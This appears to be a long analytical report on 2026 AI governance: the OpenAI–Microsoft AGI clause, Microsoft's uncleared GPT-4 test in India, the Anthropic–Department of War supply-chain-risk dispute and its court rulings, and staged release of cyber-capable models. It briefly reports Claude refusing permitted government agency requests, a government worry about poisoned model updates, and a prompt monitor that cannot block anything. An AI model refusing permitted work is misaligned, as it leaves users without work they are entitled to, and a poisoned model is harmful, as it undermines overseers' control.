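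### Four months unchanged, then a new deal

On February 27, 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, a direct competitor of Microsoft in cloud computing. The same day, OpenAI (2026) published a joint statement with Microsoft to reassure people that the announcements did not change the two companies' contract, including Microsoft's exclusive licence, the revenue share, the definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it.

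Azure remained the only cloud for stateless access to OpenAI's models, meaning access through an API that treats each request separately and keeps no memory of earlier ones. Any stateless request arising from the work with Amazon would also run on Azure. The statement left more room for other kinds of service, such as agents that remember a customer's past work.

The arrangement lasted two more months. According to The Information, as relayed in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, OpenAI planned to offer AI products on Amazon's cloud, and Microsoft was concerned that this could breach the Azure contract. Altman and Nadella reportedly negotiated the changes themselves. Microsoft (2026) announced the result on April 27:

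- Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive.
- OpenAI may sell all its products on any cloud. They still ship first on Azure, unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to" support what they need.
- Microsoft stops sharing revenue with OpenAI.
- OpenAI pays Microsoft the same percentage of revenue as before through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

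Willison reads the phrase about technology progress as the end of the AGI clause, and The Verge came to the same conclusion. A declaration of AGI would no longer stop the payments, and the announced terms do not make the licence depend on such a declaration.

The companies didn't publish the percentage or the cap. Press reports put the percentage at 20%, and the news aggregator Particle News gives the cap as $38 billion, which neither company has confirmed. If both figures are right, the payments stop once OpenAI has earned $190 billion in revenue covered by the deal, even if that happens before 2030.

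In late July 2026 some outlets reported another revision. Malik (2026), in *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset*, writes that the companies had revised their partnership "again", but the changes listed are the April ones. Ámbito, writing after Microsoft's results in October, also dates the latest restructuring to April, so the July reports seem to be late accounts of the April amendment. Ámbito names Google and Amazon among the rival cloud companies that OpenAI may now work with, so offering OpenAI's products on Google Cloud would not require another amendment.

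The table sets out what a declaration of AGI would have done under each version.

| Version | Who could declare AGI | Who verified it | What Microsoft would lose | What OpenAI would lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Not announced | Not announced | Any claim to technology beyond AGI | Microsoft as its preferred seller for that technology |
| 2023 agreement, as reported | OpenAI's board, possibly subject to the $100 billion test | No outside body reported | Models developed afterwards | Microsoft as a buyer of those models |
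| October 2025, confirmed February 2026 | OpenAI | Expert panel, members not named | Exclusivity, research rights and OpenAI's revenue share | Computing limits on Microsoft's own AGI work, and perhaps Microsoft's payments |
| April 2026 | No announced role for a declaration | Nobody | Nothing under the announced terms | Nothing under the announced terms |

### "Appropriate safety guardrails"

The October 2025 agreement was the only version whose published terms attached a safety condition to Microsoft's use of the most advanced models. The condition was "with appropriate safety guardrails". The companies did not announce who would decide what was appropriate, or whether the guardrails would apply to the model itself, to the products Microsoft built on it or to the people allowed to handle it. The expert panel's announced task was to verify AGI and did not include responsibility for guardrails.

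Suppose OpenAI had declared AGI in 2028 and the panel had agreed. Microsoft's rights covered the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run it. OpenAI might have insisted that only a small group of vetted staff could access the weights and that customers could not fine-tune the model. Microsoft might have answered that its ordinary content filters were enough. Each would have had reason to distrust the other, because OpenAI could use a strict standard to keep the best model from a competitor, and Microsoft could use a loose one to start selling sooner. They would have faced the earlier problem of telling a genuine safety condition from a pretext, with billions of dollars at stake and no one they had agreed on to settle the dispute.

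The limit on Microsoft's computing power was easier to enforce than a requirement for "appropriate" guardrails. An auditor can count the computing operations in a training run, even if the companies keep the permitted number secret, but would find it much harder to judge whether a guardrail is appropriate without a standard to compare it with.

The April 2026 announcement does not mention guardrails, the panel or the computing limits. These conditions may survive in the unpublished contract, since Microsoft announced that it would "continue" to have a licence. But the guardrails applied to models developed after AGI. If the companies no longer have a process for deciding when AGI has been reached, no model will officially count as post-AGI and the guardrails will never take effect. Under the public terms, Microsoft can use any model OpenAI produces until 2032 without any special safety condition.

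### The Bing test in India

Before the expert panel, the companies had a joint body, the Deployment Safety Board, for deciding whether a model was safe to release. According to Microsoft's account of its own safety practices, the two companies set up the board's processes in 2021 and agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release or "downstream deployment". Microsoft lists GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, among the models that went through this process.

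Microsoft was testing a Bing chatbot in India by late November 2022, more than two months before the chatbot launched in the West. Testers were already complaining on Microsoft's support forum about the same kind of erratic behaviour that later made it notorious. Futurism reported the tests in early 2023, after the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus drew attention to them.

Microsoft's first response left unclear which model the testers had been using. A spokesperson told Semafor that the company had begun testing a chat feature "based on earlier models" in India in late 2020, and that what it learned had helped shape the new Bing. But Microsoft could have started with an earlier model and switched to GPT-4 before November 2022.

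According to an investigation by The New Yorker, as summarised by the Indian outlet Madhyamam, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India against OpenAI's advice and without clearance from the joint board. Tasha McCauley, then a member of OpenAI's board of directors, heard about it informally after a board meeting in which Altman had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, said the episode was "kind of completely ignored". Microsoft's spokesperson Frank Shaw had told The New York Times that the India tests did not involve GPT-4. After The New Yorker published its investigation, Microsoft confirmed that they did.

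The incident also came up in court in 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk, an early backer of OpenAI, alleges that it abandoned its charitable mission to enrich insiders and Microsoft. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the India launch went ahead without initial safety or board approval, Courthouse News reported. According to CryptoRank, she described the model as GPT-4 and accepted that it posed no major risk, but she was concerned about the precedent and wanted safety processes that "we know are being followed reliably".

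Testimony and press investigation therefore agree on the main point, that Microsoft gave users in India access to the model before the joint review had approved it. Microsoft's claim that the board reviewed GPT-4 can also be true, because the review could have taken place between the India test and the model's public release. The evidence is weaker on who knew about the test. According to Madhyamam's summary, OpenAI advised against it, but Microsoft did not disclose it to OpenAI's leadership at the time. Both are possible if the advice came from staff who did not tell the leadership, but Madhyamam does not explain this.

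The joint board could review only what the companies brought to it. Microsoft already had the model and ran the search engine, so it could start a test without waiting for the board's decision. Both companies knew the rule, yet they publicly disputed whether Microsoft had followed it. "Appropriate safety guardrails" would have had to work between the same two companies, without even an agreed trigger for a review.

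### How much each side depends on the other

*Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports from Microsoft's quarterly filing that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the quarter to September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total. That is more than Microsoft made from Xbox, from search and advertising, or from Windows licences for PCs together with its Surface devices. The share has grown quickly. Microsoft stated in its accounts for the quarter to March that no customer had provided more than 10% of its $82.9 billion of revenue, so sales to OpenAI must have been below about $8.3 billion, unless Microsoft counted some of OpenAI's payments as something other than sales.

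Ámbito reports that Microsoft earned $24.1 billion from OpenAI in the fiscal year to June 2026, and that at September's pace it would earn $40 billion the following year. These earnings combine OpenAI's revenue share with its payments for Azure, and Microsoft does not publish the split. According to leaked documents obtained by TechCrunch, Microsoft's net receipts from revenue sharing were only $865.8 million in the first nine months of 2025, so Azure payments probably make up most of the total.

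At the end of September, OpenAI owed Microsoft $7.2 billion for services already received, equal to a little over two months of OpenAI's payments. It had owed $6 billion in June.

Bloomberg estimates that OpenAI accounts for more than half of Microsoft's AI revenue, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft’s AI business is booming*. OpenAI also accounts for much of Microsoft's commercial backlog, which is revenue under contract but not yet earned. The backlog rose from $392 billion to $625 billion in the last quarter of 2025, according to Storyboard18's *Microsoft’s OpenAI bet drives $7.6 billion profit jump*, and about 45% of it came from OpenAI. That share is roughly $280 billion, most of it presumably the new Azure commitment. By September 2026 the backlog had reached $677 billion, according to AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*.

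OpenAI is the party bound by this part of the relationship, as Anthropic is in its own computing contracts. The October 2025 summary gives no schedule for the $250 billion and no terms for what happens if OpenAI needs less, so an outsider can't tell whether it is a strict take-or-pay commitment. Even if the entire $40 billion a year went towards it, OpenAI would need more than six years to fulfil it. The commitment makes sense only if OpenAI keeps growing, and a safety pause that delayed its products would leave it with less income to pay for computing it had already agreed to buy.

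Microsoft's exposure is different because its data centres are not very specific to OpenAI. Other companies also want computing power, and Microsoft could rent most of the space to them if demand stayed high, though it would be harder to replace a customer of OpenAI's size quickly. Microsoft's shareholding gives it little protection. om.co's *What Microsoft’s 10-Q Says About OpenAI* (2026) reports that Microsoft had paid in $11.8 billion of its $13 billion commitment by March 2026 and held about 27% of the company. Ámbito puts the stake at 25% in June and 24% in September.

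Both companies have been looking for alternatives to each other. Axios' *Microsoft tops estimates as Azure passes $100 billion annually* (2026) reports that Microsoft now relies on a mix of its own and other companies' models, and that a $3.2 billion gain on its stake in Anthropic lifted its profit in the June quarter. However, on the day The Next Web says Microsoft filed its annual figures, a Microsoft executive told staff to use OpenAI's model by default. OpenAI can sell through Microsoft's rivals but still has to offer its products on Azure first. Leaving would be expensive for either company, which may be why they keep renegotiating without going to court.

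### Did the clause protect OpenAI's mission?

The argument that it did begins with ownership. Microsoft had long-term rights to everything OpenAI made, which without the clause would have included a technology that OpenAI believed could transform the world. The clause let a nonprofit board end those rights, and Microsoft had agreed to this in advance. Willison quotes a 2023 column by the financial writer Matt Levine, who imagined OpenAI's board paying investors their capped return, saying "bye" and running a superintelligence for everyone's benefit while the investors had no legal recourse. Levine was joking, but his scenario matched the terms as people then understood them.

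The clause may also have been useful without taking effect, because Microsoft risked losing access to every future model and so had a reason to bargain. In October 2025 Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing and accepted looser exclusivity, but gained rights that continued after AGI. OpenAI also wanted to restructure at the time, so nobody outside the negotiations can tell how much the clause contributed to these changes.

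The case against the AGI clause is that no one could have applied it. Altman called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, two months before signing an agreement that depended on it. The Decoder also cites Nadella, who earlier that year had dismissed the idea of a company declaring for itself that it had reached an AGI milestone. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have said that they aim to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and will "define what that means" when they get there. A research programme can reasonably work that way, but a milestone condition in a contract has to be clear enough for a court or a panel to rule against one of the parties.

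Even with a precise definition of AGI, the clause's remedy would have been weak, because Microsoft could keep using the models it already had. If AI improves gradually, the last model before AGI is nearly as capable as the first one after it, and Microsoft would have gone on selling that earlier model. The clause also did not restrict how OpenAI could use AGI. It moved control from Microsoft to OpenAI, which helps the public only if the nonprofit board really governs OpenAI.

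The events of November 2023 cast doubt on that, because the board dismissed Altman and then reinstated him within days. Nadella testified at the trial for two and a half hours, much of it about that weekend, according to Piedmont Exedra (2026). Musk's lawyers used McCauley's testimony to argue that the board could not pursue the nonprofit's mission because of Altman. That was one side's argument in a lawsuit, but a board that couldn't sustain its dismissal of the chief executive would have struggled to take future models away from the company's largest investor.

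The argument that the clause was unworkable is therefore stronger. A workable version would have needed conditions like those the Deployment Safety Board already used, under which a model that reaches a stated level of capability must pass a review before anyone deploys it, and some way to stop a company that skips the review. The companies announced no such replacement in April 2026. OpenAI gave up a power it probably could not have used and received the freedom to sell on any cloud and a cap on its payments. The public, whom the clause had supposedly protected, was not a party to the contract and received nothing in exchange.

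## Anthropic and the US Department of War: use restrictions disputed after integration

Anthropic's terms barred the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human involvement. These terms were much plainer than the "appropriate safety guardrails" that Microsoft and OpenAI never publicly defined. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had already worked under Anthropic's restrictions when it told the company in late 2025 to drop both, and Anthropic refused. In March 2026 the Department declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that can exclude a supplier from defence contracts. Contractors that had built Claude into their own products then had to work out whether they could keep it.

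### How Claude reached classified systems

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin, gives the fullest account of the history, which the two sides mostly did not dispute. US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Department's security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance, which allowed it to support classified projects. In March 2025 the Department began using Claude Gov, Anthropic's set of models for national security customers. In July 2025 the Department signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to integrate AI across its operations. A month later Anthropic agreed with the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government.

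Much of this work passed through other companies. Anthropic delivered each model to the Department or to a prime contractor, and partners ran the platforms where officials used it. Other defence contractors built Claude into products they sold to the government, or used it to make those products. The platform partners had to accept Anthropic's usage policy for Department work, so some of the terms the Department later rejected were in Anthropic's contracts with those partners.

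By January 2026 that policy was looser than the commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some kinds of intelligence collection, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Anthropic could not check whether the Department followed the policy, because it could not see the Department's prompts. It also had no technical means of enforcing the two restrictions. Claude Gov included a monitor that recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the monitor could not block anything. If an agency had used Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, Anthropic would probably have found out only if someone leaked it or a contractor mentioned it.

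A model can also refuse a request because of how its developer trained it, even if the contract allows the request. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. Nothing in the California record suggests that the agency was unhappy with the result, but the government's lawyers later repeatedly cited the episode as a reason for distrust.

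### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, an AI platform run by the Department. The Department told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and make Claude available to it, its contractors and its subcontractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but two of its restrictions. From December, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, traded emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

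Amodei gave a different reason for each restriction. He thought Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be very grave. On surveillance, Anthropic thought that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier if it decided Anthropic was the wrong one.

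On January 9, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered that "any lawful use" language go into every Department contract for AI services. This probably made a compromise with Anthropic harder to reach, because it would have been an exception to a general rule. Later that month, Amodei published a long essay calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, and newspapers reported the dispute, citing unnamed sources.

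The Department denied wanting either of the uses that Anthropic prohibited. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*, Department spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the Department did not want weapons that operate without human involvement. This did not settle the dispute, because under a contract that permits everything lawful, the government's own lawyers decide whether, say, combining many commercial databases about Americans is legal. Anthropic argued that it might well be legal.

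Amodei and Hegseth met on February 24. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and shut it out of government work. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to designate Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

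Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Department and others that relied on it. Hegseth then posted that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also barred every company that did business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, including activity unrelated to defence. Anthropic had to keep serving the Department for up to six months. OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon at about the same time.

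### Designation and removal

Michael finished the formal justification, a four-page risk memo, on March 2, after the announcement. He wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and that the risk had grown as the company held to its terms and took the dispute to the press. Hegseth made the designation on March 3 under two laws, and Anthropic received notice on March 4. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

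On March 5 the Department's chief information officer ordered its components to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks within 180 days, and applied the prohibition to all current and future defence contracts. Other agencies had already acted on the President's post. The Treasury stopped using Claude within a week, State Department staff were told to cancel everything with Anthropic, and the Department of Energy's nuclear weapons agency issued stop-work orders.

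Anthropic challenged the two designations in two courts on March 9. On March 26 Judge Lin issued a preliminary injunction that temporarily barred the government from enforcing the two social media directives and the designation before her court. The injunction (Lin, 2026) left the Department free to switch to other AI suppliers. Lin wrote that if the Department was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. Michael called the decision "a disgrace" and claimed it contained dozens of factual errors.

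On April 8 the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the other designation. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage how the Department obtained AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, reported that contractors could not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon as a result but could use it elsewhere.

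The 180 days ended on September 1. Mondaq, a legal publisher, gives September 30 as the Department's deadline for ending all Anthropic-related activity. A spokesperson later told MeriTalk that the Department had stopped using Anthropic's products, by MeriTalk's count eight months after the designation.

### The California ruling

The law at issue in California, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, dates from 2010 and lets the Secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems. It defines the danger as the risk that "an adversary" might sabotage such a system, maliciously add functions to it or otherwise undermine it. On August 27 the Northern District of California held that Anthropic did not meet this definition. Judge Lin read the law as directed at covert acts and hacks, whereas Anthropic had argued openly about contract terms. In her view, asking questions or being stubborn does not make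 a supplier a potential adversary of the United States.

By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere in the middle of an operation. A deployed Claude model is static, and Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or shut it down. The government now argued that Anthropic might deliver a poisoned new version. But the Department and its cloud providers test every new model before use, and the Department controls when to install it. Judge Lin also noted that many software vendors could try to hide something in an update, so the risk was not unique to Anthropic.

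She also found procedural failures. The law requires the Secretary to consider less drastic measures and to explain to Congress why they would not work. Hegseth's letters to the congressional committees did not include that explanation. The Department's own rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but this one came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time.

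In addition to ruling on the statute, Judge Lin held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and the Fifth by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. No mention of a supply chain risk appeared in the record of two years' cooperation or in the private emails until the dispute became public. The government conceded that Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic had no legal basis, though he had never withdrawn it.

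Anthropic lost its separate claim that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers, and the court allowed the Department to end its contracts by lawful means. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government would probably appeal.

### The Washington ruling

The second designation relied on 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). On September 25, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao upheld the designation over Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson's dissent. According to Mondaq, FASCSA covers the risk that "any person" may interfere with a product. The statute does not mention an adversary.

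FASCSA covers acts that "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate". Anthropic argued that "manipulate" had to mean something malicious, like the acts listed before it. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's account of the decision, reports that the majority held that FASCSA requires no finding of malice. It was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. Since training influences what Claude will refuse, Anthropic could affect how the Department's systems worked even if it never touched them after delivery.

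According to another law firm's summary, Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority pointed to two incidents. In one, Claude turned down questions from researchers at a government agency. In the other, Anthropic claimed that an operation the Department might carry out would break its usage terms.

The refusals were presumably those that Anthropic had helped to fix at the public health agency. The other incident looks like one that the California court described very differently. In that court's account, an Anthropic executive had questioned a use of Claude while talking to one of the Department's software vendors. The record did not show what the concern was, and Amodei had told the Department before the designation that Anthropic had no objection. If these are the same incident, the majority's evidence was weak. It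 could still suffice, because the majority asked only whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable and, Steptoe reports, resolved ambiguities in the law in the government's favour on national security grounds.

Henderson concluded that FASCSA requires the same kind of malicious intent as the 2010 law, and that the Department had therefore used FASCSA unlawfully. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that the judges were already divided at the May hearing. Katsas worried that the model would remain unpredictable and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", while Henderson attacked Hegseth's decision.

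### How far the wording explains the split

The two courts' readings of the statutes are compatible because the statutes are worded differently. The 2010 law refers to an "adversary", which does not describe a friendly supplier with firm views, while the newer law refers to a "person", which does. The Washington majority did not dispute Judge Lin's reading of the 2010 law or her conclusion that Anthropic had acted without hostile motives. It held that motives were irrelevant under the newer law.

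FASCSA's text offers some support to both the majority and the dissent. The word "maliciously" modifies only one item in the list, which suggests that the others don't require malice. But the list starts with sabotage, which is hostile by definition, and if manipulation doesn't require hostility, then almost any vendor able to change its product poses a supply chain risk. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether the term would now cover a logistics contractor that refuses to send staff into a war zone without protection, or a cloud company that threatens to stop service over unpaid bills. For this reason, the dissent's reading seems better, although a court that defers to the government on national security could reasonably choose the other.

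Both courts considered the same events but disagreed about motive, so wording doesn't explain that disagreement. The Washington majority found "no causal connection" between Anthropic's advocacy and the designation, and concluded that Hegseth acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. The panel's April order, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), had already named a refusal by Anthropic as the impetus.

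But in a California filing, the government wrote that it feared Anthropic might secretly alter its model regardless of the Department's contractual rights. Judge Lin took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have avoided the designation by signing. If she was right, Anthropic's refusal to sign is not enough to explain the designation.

The courts also disagreed about Anthropic's right to be heard. The Department had skipped the advance notice that FASCSA requires. The Washington majority called this harmless because Anthropic responded afterwards without changing Hegseth's mind. The majority also cited the urgency of a war with Iran that began within days of the dispute. Judge Lin thought earlier notice would have mattered, because Anthropic could have corrected the Department's mistake about its access to deployed models before anyone signed anything.

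| | California, August 27 | Washington, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 (FASCSA) |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Hostile intent | Required | Not required; Henderson disagreed |
| Skipped procedures | Serious errors | Harmless |
| Why the Department acted | To punish public criticism | Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Practical result | Blocks the wider bans on agencies and contractors | Lets the Department keep Claude out of its own contracts |

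On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Courts rarely grant such petitions, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks this one has a better chance than most because of the dissent and the conflict with California. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects a rehearing and points to three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had sided with the executive, though three cases are a small basis for a forecast. Foretek (2026) reports that the government urged the court on November 18 to refuse, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance. As of late November the court had not announced a decision.

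### The argument for the Department

If a unit is using Claude to sort incoming reports during an attack and the model refuses a request, or the supplier's terms appear to prohibit it, the commander can't pause the attack to consult a lawyer or install a different model. A military that has built its procedures around one product is therefore vulnerable when it has the least time to replace it. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier reserving control over lawful military uses once its technology has become critical to a mission.

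The Department's best evidence is Michael's account, in a court declaration, of a meeting on December 4, 2025. He stated that Anthropic's leaders told him the Department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to either restriction. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but to a military planner it would mean that someone at a software company has to answer the phone before an operation can go ahead. Voters have some control over the armed forces because they elect the president, but they have no such control over Amodei.

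All of this is a better reason to buy from someone else, or to insist on unrestricted terms before integration, than to declare a company a danger to national security. Hegseth had told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers to choose from. In his post he also required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for months, which would make no sense if he expected sabotage. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Department, was starting to use it.

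### The argument for Anthropic

Developers know where their products fail, and the restriction on autonomous weapons resembles an aircraft-part maker's warning that a part will not bear a certain load. No one accuses the maker of seizing a veto over the air force. The surveillance restriction rests more on a moral judgement about the rights of Americans, on which Anthropic has no special expertise. But a company does not need expertise to decline a sale, as long as it leaves the customer free to go elsewhere, and Anthropic offered to help the Department move to another supplier. Anthropic had also stated both restrictions from the beginning, and the Department signed the agreement anyway.

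Punishment also affects companies that were not involved. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies told the California court that the government's actions would discourage open professional debate about the dangers of AI. Other developers would have learned that they could lose most of their defence customers by publicly telling the government about a model's limits.

The weak point in Anthropic's position is that its offer to leave could not take effect quickly. Removing Claude took the Department many months, some of them during a war, and meanwhile it depended on a supplier it had fallen out with. A second supplier already in place, or an exit right with a tested transition plan, would have dealt with most of the Department's legitimate worry without requiring it to win the argument over the two restrictions.

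### What it cost the contractors

Contractors that had adapted their products to Claude, in some cases accepting Anthropic's terms to do so, had no say when the Department rejected those terms. In a post that stood until the March injunction, Hegseth told every company that worked with the military to stop all dealings with Anthropic, and law firms advised clients to reconsider the relationship. Trade associations described the results to the California court as "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray". Their members did not know what to do about products that already contained work done with Claude's help, and some had to re-engineer what they sold to the Department.

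The dispute also hurt Anthropic's business outside defence. One partner, whose contract with Anthropic was worth several million dollars a year, replaced Claude with a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with questions and fears about being associated with it.

In the earlier example, the firm that spent $10 million on integration loses $6 million whether the developer raises its price as far as it can or a government ban makes the developer unavailable. The loss from a ban is unusual because the developer doesn't collect that money, as it would after a price rise, and also loses its $8 million fee. A contractor that lost access to Anthropic through a ban would also have trouble recovering its loss through contract law, because Anthropic has not broken its promise to the contractor.

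Since September the rules have been narrower than Hegseth's post but not much easier to apply. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which governs federal purchasing, a FASCSA order prohibits a contractor from using the excluded product "as part of the performance of the contract". According to Mondaq, a contractor doesn't have to remove Claude until a contracting officer directs it to in writing, and may be able to keep using it for unrelated commercial or back-office work. If it does, it should keep records showing that this work is separate from its contract work, including work by subcontractors and suppliers.

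The Department did not wait for these steps. Earlier in 2026 it had asked contractors to certify that they were not using Anthropic's products. As of mid-October it had not posted a formal exclusion order in the government's contractor database, which Steptoe considers necessary for applying the ban broadly. The Department had also suggested that the ban covers certain computer systems even when contractors use them for other work, which may go further than FASCSA allows. Cautious contractors will probably remove more than they have to, at their own expense.

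### What it cost Anthropic

Without the designation, refusing the Department's terms would have cost Anthropic at most Claude's place on Department systems and the remainder of an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. With both the designation and Hegseth's ban in force, the company estimated that it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other customers connected with the Department, and that its total 2026 revenue would fall by "multiple billions of dollars". Most of the lost revenue would have come from private companies that had no dispute with Anthropic. Hegseth's post had thus made refusal many times more expensive than losing the contract, and Judge Lin described this part of the post as a secondary boycott.

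These figures are Anthropic's own estimates, prepared for a lawsuit, of its losses if the bans took full effect, which the March injunction prevented. The government cited reports from April and June that Anthropic's revenue was growing to argue that the company had suffered no real stigma. Judge Lin gave this little weight because her injunction had been in force throughout the period. The actual loss is therefore unknown and probably much smaller than the estimate. Some of the defence revenue in the estimate is still at risk because the Washington ruling keeps Anthropic out of the Department's own contracts. The larger sums depended on the wider bans, which a permanent injunction now blocks.

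## Claude Mythos and GPT-6 Astra: access released in steps

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and restricted who could have it. Its dispute with the Department of War was about what a customer could do with a model it already had. That September, OpenAI restricted who could use the most advanced cybersecurity functions of GPT-6 Astra. Both developers widened access in steps. They wrote the conditions for each step themselves, judged who had met them, and changed them several times within the year.

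### Partners, verified users and the public

Developers stage access when a capability helps both defenders and attackers. A model that finds software flaws can help companies repair them or criminals exploit them. If everyone gets the model on the same day, attackers can start before defenders have fixed anything.

The developer first gives the model, with few restrictions, to selected partners, usually organisations whose software many others depend on. It also takes applications from users who prove their identity and describe their security work. The public gets a version with stronger safeguards. The developer trains the model to refuse certain requests, screens requests and answers with separate software called classifiers, and watches accounts for suspicious patterns.

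Public access can come partway through a staged release. Anthropic released a safeguarded version of Mythos to everyone two months after announcing its first partners and four months before individuals could apply for a less restricted version.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7 as part of Project Glasswing, a programme for using the model in cyber defence. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The eleven outside launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Many partners had been using the model for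 several weeks before the announcement.

The partners publicly promised to use the model for defensive security work and to share information and best practices with one another "to the extent they're able". The announcement contains no penalty for a partner that shares nothing. Anthropic's promises were more specific. It offered up to $100 million in usage credits, gave $4 million to open-source security organisations and promised to report publicly on the results within 90 days. After using up the credits, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

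On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare companies. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got access. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the main test for choosing them was whether a successful attack on the organisation's code could be catastrophic. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the new partners could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access.

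This test favoured organisations with many users over those with the best security teams, and gave companies no clear way to ask for access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic, which was still working on a formal access programme and had given no date for it.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

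On June 9 Anthropic released the model's successor as Claude Fable 5 for the public and as Claude Mythos 5 "for a vetted few" (Forrester, *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, 2026). Fable's extra safeguards block some requests and route others away from the model.

A week earlier, Anthropic had written that public release would need safeguards strong enough to stop misuse and precise enough to allow legitimate work. It said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built them yet. Anthropic seems to have settled for safeguards that are strong but imprecise. Dianne Penn, a head of product at the company, told Axios that it was being deliberately conservative and that Fable might refuse some legitimate security work.

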